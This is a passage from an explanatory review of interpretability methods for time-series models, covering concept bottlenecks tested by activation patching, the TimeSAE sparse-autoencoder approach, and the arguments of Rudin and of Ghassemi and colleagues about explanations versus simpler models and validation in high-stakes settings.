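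$$(1 - \alpha)\,\text{forecast error} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \mathrm{CKA}_i\right)$$

and the researchers used $\alpha = 0.3$ for the real datasets. On electricity consumption, the two named parts reached similarities of 0.80 for the linear model and 0.99 for the hour.

Part of a network can resemble a concept without affecting the forecast, so van Sprang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the hour-of-day part did affect it. They shifted the timestamps in the electricity data by up to 23 hours, which made the forecasts worse, and then replaced that part's activations with those from a run with the correct timestamps. When the bottleneck was in the layer's MLP block, this returned the error almost to its original level for every shift.

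This experiment is cleaner than the one on the speaker classifier because the donor and recipient differed only in their timestamps, so the patch could not carry over any other difference between two recordings. It is good evidence that the shifted times harmed the forecast almost entirely through the part of the network named after them. However, the patch has little use as a repair, since anyone who knows the correct timestamps can put them back into the input.

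The bottleneck reduced accuracy modestly on four of six real datasets. The MLP version's squared error was 1% to 12% higher on those four than that of the researchers' own network without a bottleneck, and lower on the other two. The free part of the bottleneck weakens the explanation because it can carry information that doesn't match any named concept. The concepts must also be available before training. The hour is already in the data, but for an ECG classifier, cardiologists might have to label many recordings by hand. The experiments covered only forecasting, so the effect on a classifier's accuracy is unknown.

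### What TimeSAE reads

*TimeSAE*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses a sparse autoencoder to encode the time series itself. According to the paper, the method needs no access to the model's structure, parameters or activations. It therefore explains the model through learned features of the input, without looking inside the network.

The encoder turns a series into a few active concepts, and the decoder turns these back into a series. Training requires the rebuilt series to resemble the original and to get nearly the same output from the model being explained. The dictionaries for ECG networks had no such requirement. To measure a concept's effect, TimeSAE changes the concept, decodes the result into a new series and runs the model on it. The causal claim is therefore about changes to the input. Networks A and B, which compute $|x_2 - x_1|$ by different routes, would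 respond identically to every such change, so TimeSAE could not distinguish them.

The TimeSAE paper proves that its method ranks the effects of two changes correctly if its approximation errors are small enough, but doesn't guarantee that they will be in a given application. In the experiments, the researchers removed the relevant concepts and measured the squared change in the model's output. TimeSAE scored highest on three of five datasets. On ECGs, it scored 1.78, compared with 1.86 for CounTS, an earlier method, and 0.92 for Integrated Gradients. A method can also score higher by removing more of the signal, so matching the sizes of the edits would make the comparison fairer.

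### Simpler models, or better validation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. For decisions with serious consequences, she recommended models that people can understand directly, and held that these are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities.

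Results on time series give her argument mixed support. In the 2024 tests by Serramazza and colleagues, a linear classifier detected a conduction disorder in ECGs with 0.949 accuracy, close to ConvTran's 0.967. On eight channels of the military press data, it reached only 0.571, compared with 0.844. In forecasting, the linear model that van Sprang and colleagues used as a concept had lower errors than all their transformers on four of six datasets. The gap on weather data, 0.006 against 0.269, is large enough that someone should check whether both models had the same task.

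One reply to Rudin is that individual raw measurements are rarely meaningful, so someone must first find features that are. For example, a linear classifier on ROCKET's random filters has a simple form but is no easier to understand. Another reply is that an explanation can leave out most of a model and still answer the user's question correctly, as when a frequency map shows that the model depends on noise.

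In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanations cannot justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. A heat map marks a region, but the clinician has to guess what the model found there and may assume it was a medically sensible feature. They recommended thorough validation instead, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

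Named latents are meant to fill that gap, but a wrong name could mislead a clinician even more than an unlabelled heat map. A stronger reply is that validation covers only the cases someone has collected. If a hospital records all its sickest patients on one type of machine, a classifier could score well by recognising the machine, and an explanation might give the first hint of this. The kidney injury networks support both sides. Ordinary test data did not show their differences, but a broader set of tests revealed them without an explanation.
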